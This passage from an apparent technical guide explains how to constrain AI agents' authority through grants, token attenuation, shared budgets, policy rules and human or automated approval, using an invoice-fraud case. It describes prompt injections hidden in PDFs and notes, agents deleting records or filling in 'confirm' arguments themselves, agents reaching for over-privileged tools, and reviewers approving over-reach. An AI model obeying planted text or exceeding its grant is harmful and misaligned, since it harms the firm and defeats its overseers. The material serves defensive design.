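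The proof also doesn't rule out an attacker influencing what the agent does within the grant. If the bookkeeper lets the assistant send a report to either Alice or Bob, hidden text may determine which of them gets it. It may also make the agent stop early or do permitted things in a harmful order. To limit this, Wei and Xiong give each source a fixed role. A source of data can inform the content of a message, a source of evidence can settle a choice that the grant left open, and only a source of authority can change the grant. For the invoice firm, the order database could count as evidence of which order to pay, while a supplier's PDF would only ever be data.

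### A genuine payment and a fraudulent one

Suppose the firm owes a timber merchant 312 euros for order 1043. The host creates a grant that allows the assistant to read that order, make one payment of 312 euros to the merchant's account, T, and send a confirmation to the merchant's address. The assistant then reads the PDF with the white text, which contains an instruction to pay 480 euros to the fraudster's account, F.

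| Call | Declared effect | In the grant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 312 euros to T | Spend 312 euros, to T | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay 480 euros to F | Spend 480 euros, to F | No | Refused |
| Pay 312 euros to F | Spend 312 euros, to F | No | Refused |
| Change the merchant's account to F | Alter a supplier record | No | Refused |
| Pay 312 euros to T again | Spend 312 euros, to T | Yes, but the budget is used up | Refused |

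The grant stops the fraud because it names the account, which the firm's general limit of 500 euros doesn't.

If the payment tool accepts a supplier's name, the declaration has to include the account number recorded under that name. Otherwise someone could alter the supplier record after the firm issues the grant, and a payment "to the timber merchant" would pass the check and go to F. The check can't help if F was already in the record when the host created the grant, so the bookkeeper's phone call before any change of account still matters.

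### Checking again when the action happens

A call may pass the check some time before it takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue while market conditions change and the agent's trading limit falls. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will still place the order.

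Shajari's remedy is to number each state of the agent's authority. The order carries number 41. When the limit is lowered, the number advances to 42, and the program that places orders rejects anything with an old number. The order can go ahead only if it passes another check under the new limit. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, so the results show that the logic works in one setting but not how it would perform on a real exchange.

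The invoice firm has the same problem if it collects payments during the day and sends them to the bank at five o'clock. If the owner lowers the limit from 500 euros to 300 at four, a 400-euro payment from that morning should not go out. So the last program the firm controls before payments reach the bank should repeat the check.

### Passing authority to helper agents

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents. The invoice assistant might have one helper look up orders and another pay invoices. Each helper is another model that hidden text can mislead, and it shouldn't automatically receive the assistant's full authority.

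Attenuation means passing on authority only in equal or narrower form. In Wei and Xiong's terms, the set of effects in the helper's grant, C′, must satisfy C′ ⊆ C. The helper's grant must also keep every obligation and condition in the original, though it may add more. If every agent in a chain follows this rule, each grant fits inside the one before it and so inside the first. The nested `act` claims described earlier record who has handled a request but don't narrow authority, so attenuation needs a separate mechanism.

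Macaroons, a type of token from 2014, build it into the mathematics. The bank makes a macaroon with a secret key k and a function H that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction, called a caveat, without contacting the bank:

s₀ = H(k, token name)

s₁ = H(s₀, "amount ≤ 500")

s₂ = H(s₁, "payee = timber merchant")

The assistant holds s₁. It computes s₂ and gives the helper that value along with the list of caveats. The helper can add more caveats in the same way, but it can't remove the restriction on the payee, because that would require recovering s₁ from s₂. The bank knows k, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the value it receives. It then allows the payment only if every caveat is true.

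Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it within the limits set by its caveats. Sharma and colleagues add that the caveats are fixed values, so a caveat can limit a payment to 100 dollars, but not to a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

Newer designs chain signed credentials for messages between agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange work. Its signed "agent card" establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. An extension called cA2A adds a record of each hand-over and credentials that narrow the authority being passed on. Wei and Xiong report that cA2A's developers tested it on 5,400 generated chains, and that it rejected credentials that someone had replayed or spliced in from another chain. Checking the chain took about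 0.22 milliseconds per hop on their equipment, so ten hops would take about 2.2 milliseconds, far less than a model needs to write a call.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose keeping the limits out of the token. They object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. In their system, a central graph records which user or agent has delegated what to whom, and the system checks the graph on every request. A delegation can depend on conditions, such as being inside the company's network, and the company can withdraw it in one place. The drawback is that every service must be able to query the graph, which is easier inside one company than between several.

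*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding-agent system in which the host sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any text from the code repository or any tool output. When the agent later creates a helper, it requests authority for the helper in the same call that assigns the work, and that authority must derive from the ceiling. Hidden text in a file may still lead the agent to request too much authority for a helper, but it can't change the ceiling, because the host set it before the agent read the file.

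### One budget for several agents

Attenuation limits each helper separately, so two helpers can still overspend a shared budget, as the two simultaneous payments described earlier did. If 500 euros remain of the firm's monthly limit and both helpers check the budget at the same moment before each paying a 300-euro invoice, both checks pass and the firm exceeds its limit by 100 euros.

| Step | Checking the balance only | Reserving the money first |
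|---|---|---|
| First helper asks | 500 euros remain, so it may pay 300 | The ledger reserves 300 euros and 200 remain |
| Second helper asks | 500 euros still remain, so it may pay 300 | Only 200 euros remain, so the ledger refuses |
| Payments made | 600 euros | 300 euros |
| Result | 100 euros over the limit | 200 euros left |

The ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. In an ordinary database, a single command can do this:

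```sql
UPDATE budget
SET available = available - 300
WHERE month = '2026-12' AND available >= 300;
```

The database runs the two helpers' commands one after the other. The first changes one row. The second finds no row with at least 300 euros available and changes nothing, so the host refuses the payment.

Wei and Xiong prove that this works for any number of helpers. If B is the budget, the ledger accepts a reservation only when

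reserved + spent ≤ B

would still be true afterwards. Completing a payment moves money from "reserved" to "spent" and leaves the total unchanged, so the total never exceeds B. If the bank rejects a payment, the ledger releases the reservation. If nobody knows whether the payment went through, the ledger counts the money as spent until the bank confirms what happened. A host that can't reach the ledger must refuse payments, or the guarantee fails just when the records are least reliable.

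The guarantee covers only one budget. An agent, or someone misleading it, could split a large job into twelve tasks with 500 euros each and spend 6,000. The firm therefore has to track its monthly limit of 5,000 euros in a ledger shared by all tasks, and each task should reserve its allowance there before it begins.

### Rules written by people and models

The check is only as good as its rules. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses "excessive agency" for agents that keep permissions they don't need and "insufficient agency" for agents that fail to use tools they do need. Loose rules permit excessive agency, and strict rules can cause insufficient agency. An evaluation that counts only blocked attacks will favour rules that block everything.

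Progent's rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. One for the invoice assistant might look like this in simplified form:

```text
allow send_payment
when payee in [T, U, V] and amount <= 500
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and refuses a call that matches no rule. The rules' conditions refer only to the current call's arguments, so to enforce a monthly total, the firm would also need a ledger like the one above, or something that rewrites the rule after each payment.

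People can write all the rules themselves, but few will do so for every new request. In the current version of Progent, an organisation writes permanent rules and a language model drafts the rest for each task, using the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The model may then propose changes as the agent learns more, for example to limit messages to a recipient whose address the agent has just found.

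Hidden text could influence these later proposals, so Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical statements, to compare the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If so, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. In the tests, 6% of changes did.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the data-labelling systems described earlier. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every request for more permission. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced the success rate to 2.5%, and careful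 human review of the rules reduced it to zero.

Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all the attacks, so knowledge of the particular system still matters a lot.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen those rules. The solver partly addresses the second objection by preventing the rules from being loosened without approval. But it can't distinguish a reasonable request from a fraudulent one, so whoever approves the change has to make that judgment.

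### Rules taken from the user's request

Sharma and colleagues go further with PAuth, which treats the request itself as the authorisation. Suppose a user types "If my Citi credit card balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The process is as follows:

1. The user signs the request, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank has its own language model translate the request into a short program in a restricted language. These models see only the request and descriptions of the tools, so a malicious web page can't reach them.
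3. Ordinary code at Chase extracts the part of the program that concerns Chase. It expects one transfer to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four, and only if the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

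If hidden text leads the agent to request 301 dollars, or a transfer to someone else, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. No scope or caveat written in advance could have included the 300 dollars, because nobody knew the balance yet.

In a test based on AgentDojo, PAuth stopped all 634 improper calls, which the researchers made by changing arguments, substituting tools or skipping conditions. It accepted all 100 legitimate tasks after the researchers rewrote vague requests to include every detail. With the original wording, it accepted 71 and prompted the user about the other 29. The 71% is the better guide to ordinary use, because people write requests such as "add her to the necessary channels". The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task, and each service pays for its own.

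PAuth would often have to question the bookkeeper, because an instruction like "Pay today's invoices if they match an order" depends on what a model reads in a PDF, and PAuth treats any value a model extracts as unpredictable. If a parser or the order database supplied the figures in signed envelopes, the bank could check them. Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, and a firm can put a trusted proxy in front of a service that hasn't adopted it. The proxy checks each call and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. But the service or proxy that checks the call needs the text of the user's request, and MCP is designed to keep conversations away from tool servers.

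### The smallest set of scopes

When a service offers only OAuth scopes, an agent can still be limited to the narrowest ones that cover its task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which tools each of a service's scopes permits, and treats a scope that permits more tools as more sensitive. When an agent submits a plan, a solver finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every tool in it. The user approves any new scopes, much as phone users approve an app's access to the camera. MiniScope holds the credentials and refuses calls outside the approved scopes.

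Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1% to 7% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models scored 70% to 83% for optimality and open ones 20% to 34%. Using the solver, they also found that six connectors in real products had more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted users for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

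*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't address whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. One plan might need permission to read a whole mailbox, and another to read and move messages in a single folder. Neither permission includes the other, so the solver's choice depends on the weights somebody assigned to them.

A more serious limit is that MiniScope works at the level of scopes. If the invoice assistant has a legitimate bill to pay, it needs `payments:create`, and that scope also permits the 480-euro payment to the fraudster. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent extra calls within an approved scope.

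| System | Who or what sets the rules | Improper calls | Interruptions in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | People write permanent rules and a model drafts the rest | 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 3.9% on ASB | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| PAuth | Each service translates the user's request | None of 634 got through | 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording |
| MiniScope | A solver chooses from existing scopes | Refuses calls outside the approved scopes only | 18% to 60% confirmation rate |

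The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because they are shares of different things. The invoice firm does the same job every day with six tools, so it should write its rules by hand and have the host fill in each day's orders, accounts and amounts. Having a model draft new rules would add a source of error and save little work. A general assistant that books flights and edits contracts has no fixed job, so having a model draft its rules is worth the risk if a person reviews any added permissions.

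### When agents choose the stronger tool

A strict check matters even when nobody is attacking. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios. As mentioned earlier, six of the models used a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Each model had a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had modest privileges, and three had more than the task needed. The modest tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. A model failed a scenario if it used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had a modest one to try.

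The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Most of GPT-5.2's failures came after tool faults. It chose a powerful tool in 53 of 544 scenarios (9.7%), but did so immediately in only five (less than 1%). In 13 others it tried one modest tool first, and in 35 it tried two. The overall rates therefore describe work with unreliable tools. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the PocketOS deletion followed a similar pattern, in which an agent met an obstacle and looked for a stronger credential.

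The simplest precaution is to leave powerful tools out of the list the model receives. When a task may need one, the policy check can require a specific reason for using it, such as a refusal for lack of permission. A dropped connection shouldn't count as a reason.

### Adjusting authority as work proceeds

The elastic scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, which leases extra authority for a price, tries to influence which option the model chooses. Current tools rarely let the model compare how much authority its options require. The elastic scheme shows the model a price for each option and for any authority it holds but isn't using, and lets it give authority back early. Repeated requests raise the price. If the agent regularly needs more than its small starting allowance, the scheme prompts the owner to consider a permanent change.

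The owner also sets an "envelope", the maximum permissions the agent can ever lease, and the organisation's security staff limit which permissions can be combined. The properties in Meta's Rule of Two stay with the session even after the agent gives back the permission that introduced them, because the text it has read is still in its context. Helper agents also inherit these properties.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, each multiplied by a factor that rises as the session nears a forbidden combination. For the invoice assistant, the rate for permission to make payments would be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 units a minute in a fresh session. After the assistant had read a stranger's email, the rate would rise to 3 × 3 = 9. Once it had also read the firm's private order records, it couldn't get the permission for any number of units. The bookkeeper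 would have to start a separate session for the payment and pass it only the order number.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later tested the part about visible prices. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege class and cost to its description. Use of excessive privilege fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the content.

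On most models, however, the prices alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the less powerful ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%. The tests did not cover the scheme's budget or expiring leases. Even in the best case, the model failed to finish safely almost half the time, so showing prices can reduce how many calls the check refuses but can't replace the check.

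## Choosing which actions need approval, and who gives it

Rules can settle most of the invoice assistant's calls, but the policy check has to hold some of them because they depend on facts that only a person knows, such as whether the firm agreed to a price rise over the phone. Each held call delays the work and takes up some of the reviewer's attention, so the designer has to decide which calls run without approval, which never run, and which are worth interrupting someone for.

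### Sorting the calls

Five questions help a firm decide whether an action needs approval. Can the firm easily undo the action? Does it affect anyone outside the firm? How much money is at stake, counting similar actions that day? Is anything about it new, such as a payee the firm has never paid? Did the user ask for the action, or did the agent come up with it?

Many software practitioners already judge an agent's request for permission by the kind of access it involves and whether it fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

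It is easy to misjudge whether the user asked for an action, because an action can serve the user's goal without being what they requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although the user had not chosen that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

A payment is hard to reverse, but requiring approval for it may add little if the host takes the account number from the supplier record and the price from the order, because the bookkeeper then has little left to judge. Approval is most useful when the approver knows something that the firm's records don't contain.

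| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail, read an attachment, look up an order | Runs | Changes nothing, and the read limits already apply |
| Pay the order price to the account on file, up to 500 euros | Runs | The firm's records fix the payee and the amount |
| Pay a supplier for the first time | Bookkeeper decides | The firm has no history with this account |
| Pay an invoice that differs from its order | Bookkeeper decides | Somebody must accept or dispute the difference |
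| Pay more than 500 euros | Refused | The bookkeeper makes large payments directly |
| Change a supplier's account number | Refused | The task never needs it |
| Confirm receipt to the address on file | Runs | The text is fixed and commits the firm to nothing |
| Accept a new price or deadline by email | Bookkeeper decides | The supplier may rely on the answer |

If 34 of the month's 40 invoices match an order from a supplier the firm has paid before, the bookkeeper reviews six payments instead of 40.

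A limit on individual payments needs to be combined with a limit on their total, or an agent can get around it by splitting a 900-euro invoice into two payments of 450. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated this kind of splitting in *Approve What, Exactly?*. It succeeded every time when the rules applied only to each payment separately, and never when they also limited the total over a short period.

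The owner should make these choices before the assistant starts work, because people usually postpone them if they can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 81% of their rules were "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent wants to act.

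The rule-writing group blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action individually, though Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Most of the excess actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked, so the rules did little to settle decisions in advance. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

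### Who asks in practice

MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but this recommendation leaves open which program should ask for approval. The host can prompt the user before it forwards a call. The tool server can also ask the user through MCP's elicitation feature, if the host can relay the question. The developers of each program may assume that the other will ask. For example, the developers of one mapping server left its confirmation step off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

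In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides in November from the programs' source code. For servers, they sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 others at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is a broader definition than MCP's own destructive hint.

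They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. Another 8.9% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as setting an argument called `confirm` to true. Fewer than 1% require confirmation from a person. Language models did most of the labelling. Two people who rechecked 60 tools agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of them, but thought the models had labelled a few reversible or harmless actions as destructive.

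Asking the user through elicitation often fails too. The researchers found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of them go ahead anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and only 38 block the action.

They examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. These were all 16 toolkits and 16 of the applications, including Cline, Goose and n8n. Seven applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user. Of the other two, one decided from the tools' labels and one used a language model as the reviewer.

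Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application, and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no approval step in either the application or the server. That is close to the 64% of applications that never prompt for approval, because so few servers add an approval step when the application lacks one. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of calls or users. An application with a thousand users counts as much as one with a million, and many users change the default settings.

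The researchers also tested what happens when nobody asks for approval. They told agents to delete one note from a list that contained a hidden instruction to delete another note, called "tax records 2025". Four of the five low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the tool required a `confirm` argument, the models often set it to true themselves, even when the hidden text didn't mention it. A value the model can fill in therefore doesn't count as approval.

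### What more prompts would cost

Yao and colleagues calculate that if every host prompted for each tool that its server hadn't labelled as read-only or non-destructive, the share of application pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools wrongly labelled as safe. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers' software missed many destructive tools, some of which are also mislabelled this way.

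This would also cause many needless prompts. Among tools that the software had wrongly classified as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Changing the servers would achieve less. If every host could relay a server's questions, 56.7% of pairs would still lack approval, because most servers never send any. If every destructive tool required a person's answer before running, no pair would lack approval, but in 71% the tool would refuse to run because the host can't relay the question.

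The invoice firm can avoid this trade-off because it has inspected its six tools and knows which ones change things. Its host doesn't need to prompt for harmless tools just because they have no label. The administrator should still test the host's behaviour by connecting a tool that deletes a dummy note and asking the assistant to use it.

### How well people review

Asking for approval more often protects users only if they read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous.

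Other evidence suggests that people tire of approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval.

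To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

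Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore lowered the testers' catch rate, but it explains only part of why they missed so many, since they missed five in six even when fresh. Their main job was to write code, and each prompt interrupted it.

The 13.6% rate may not hold for people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer without stopping. The testers worked in a test environment, so they would lose nothing if a command destroyed the code. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and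 2.4% of those with auto mode. People choose a mode to suit the work, though, so that difference may partly reflect what they were doing.

The evidence still shows that an approval prompt can't be relied on to stop a dangerous command, but it applies much less to a bookkeeper who sees six requests a month and has to explain any missing money.

### How an automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, tools that only read run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits. A separate language model, called a classifier, reviews every other call, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any call it flagged. If it blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,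 the system goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and avoids exposing the classifier to instructions hidden in a web page or an invoice. The drawback is missing context. If a call cancels "job 123", the classifier doesn't have the earlier result that shows whose job that is.

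In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's own staff.

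An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion.

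Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Stronger models from the same vendors didn't reliably do better. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the limits to the requests and resubmitted those actions, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of them, down from 67% to 92%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits added, they attempted no excessive actions.

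This result and the 89% are compatible because they measure different abilities. Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous, while the benchmark's actions were wrong only because they broke a rule that nobody had written down. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers took the added limits from its answer key, so they left none out. Real users will forget some. Still, adding limits takes little effort. The bookkeeper could change "Pay today's invoices if they match an order" to "Pay today's invoices if they match an order that has arrived and isn't in dispute, and use only accounts on file."

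Once the limits were explicit, showing the reviewers the results of earlier tool calls also helped, reducing misses from 9% to 2% in a common test across several models. But hidden instructions arrive through those results. It is safer for the host to look up the facts in records that outsiders can't edit, and give the reviewer only the account holder's name and the order price.

A reviewer also needs to treat missing authority as reason enough to block an action. In one run, Codex's reviewer recognised that the user had probably not authorised 30 medium-risk actions, but it approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

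### Expected misses in 200 requests

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests and two of them are dangerous. The expected number of dangerous requests the reviewer misses is twice the reviewer's miss rate.

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed | Expected misses out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Planted commands | 86.4% | 1.73 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | Planted commands | About 95% | 1.90 |
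| Auto mode | Planted commands | 11.0% | 0.22 |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of excess | 17% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Limits not stated | 54% | 1.08 |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Limits stated | 8% | 0.17 |

At the rates for planted commands, a person would catch both dangerous requests less than 2% of the time, and auto mode would catch both about 79% of the time. But if the agent makes 200 requests every working day, two of them dangerous, auto mode would still miss about one dangerous request a week on average. If an automated reviewer lets people run their agents for longer, it could miss a smaller share of dangerous requests but more of them in total.

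The rate of needless blocks varies just as much. At the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's own traffic, the reviewer would wrongly block about one of the 198 harmless requests. On the ambiguous tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 37% of legitimate actions, and at that rate it would block about 73 of the 198.

An automated reviewer can also select which requests a person sees. If it sent everything it blocked to the bookkeeper instead of returning it to the agent, the bookkeeper would get fewer than three requests, about 1.8 dangerous and 0.8 harmless. That leaves time to read each one properly, but this may not be enough. In one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

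### What a good request shows

Many approval requests give people too little information to judge the action. "Allow send_payment?" leaves out the payee and the amount. Even a complete command can fail to show what it will do. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

The host should build the approval request from the pending call, not from the model's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. In one case, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had secretly added an attacker's address as a blind copy. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused when they saw a card that listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from cards.

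The cards also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. The experiment shows that a description can leave out the evidence of an attack. It doesn't measure how often people would spot that evidence on a card, because no people took part.

Some harm isn't visible in the tool call itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. Hidden text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

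They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
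| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The consequence statement seems to have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, its advantage over the log could be due to chance. Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did, and may stop expecting them.

A good request has to be rare because requests take time to read. At 33.2 seconds each, reading 200 requests would take about an hour and 50 minutes, while the bookkeeper's six would take just over three minutes.

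For an invoice that is higher than its order, the request could look like this:

| What the bookkeeper sees | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|
| Pay 460 euros to the timber merchant, account ending 2290 | The pending call |
| You asked: "Pay today's invoices if they match an order" | The bookkeeper's own message |
| Order 1051 was for 420 euros, so this is 40 euros more | The order database |
| The firm has paid this account 11 times | The payment records |
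| Approving accepts the higher price, and the firm may not get the money back | A fixed text for this kind of payment |

None of these lines comes from the model. If the host also shows the model's explanation, it should label that explanation as unverified. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks on an approver who trusted the agent's words succeeded 54% of the time even when the accurate card was on the screen, and 5% of the time when the explanation was removed.

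The bookkeeper should be able to refuse only this payment or stop all payments to the supplier. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked.

After approval, the host must run exactly the call that it showed the approver. Kodathala and colleagues found that the call could still change between approval and execution in four of the eight agent toolkits where they could test this.

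### Approving a plan or a call

People seem to review plans more actively than single calls. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the work in terms the user cares about. However, people often reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

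Some products, such as the coding agent Devin, replace approval of each step with approval of the plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This reduces interruptions, but the plan leaves out details that nobody knows yet. When the bookkeeper approves "pay the invoices that match an order", the assistant hasn't yet read the PDF with the white text. Approving the plan can't count as approving the fraudster's account number, because the plan didn't contain it.

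An approved plan works better as the grant for the task, with any call outside it held for separate approval.

Leaving approval to the end of a task avoids interruptions too, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found it to be the most common arrangement in current agents. It works for a draft, which the user can still correct, but not for a payment, which by then has reached somebody else's account.

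The firm can get much of the benefit of both methods by collecting the payments that need approval and showing them to the bookkeeper together at the end of the day, before the bank receives any. The bookkeeper is then interrupted only once, at a convenient time, and sees the exact payee and amount for each payment. The approval should cover only that list, so that the assistant can't add a payment afterwards.

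### Keeping people on high-stakes actions

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For routine coding, the evidence favours auto mode over a person who clicks through hundreds of approval prompts. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

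One reason is the size of the possible loss. Missing 11% of dangerous commands may be acceptable when each would take an hour to undo, but not when one could empty the firm's account. People also know limits they have never written down, as the benchmark with unstated rules shows. And users can't easily examine or correct an automated reviewer. Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that they often force users to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer that offers little transparency or control.

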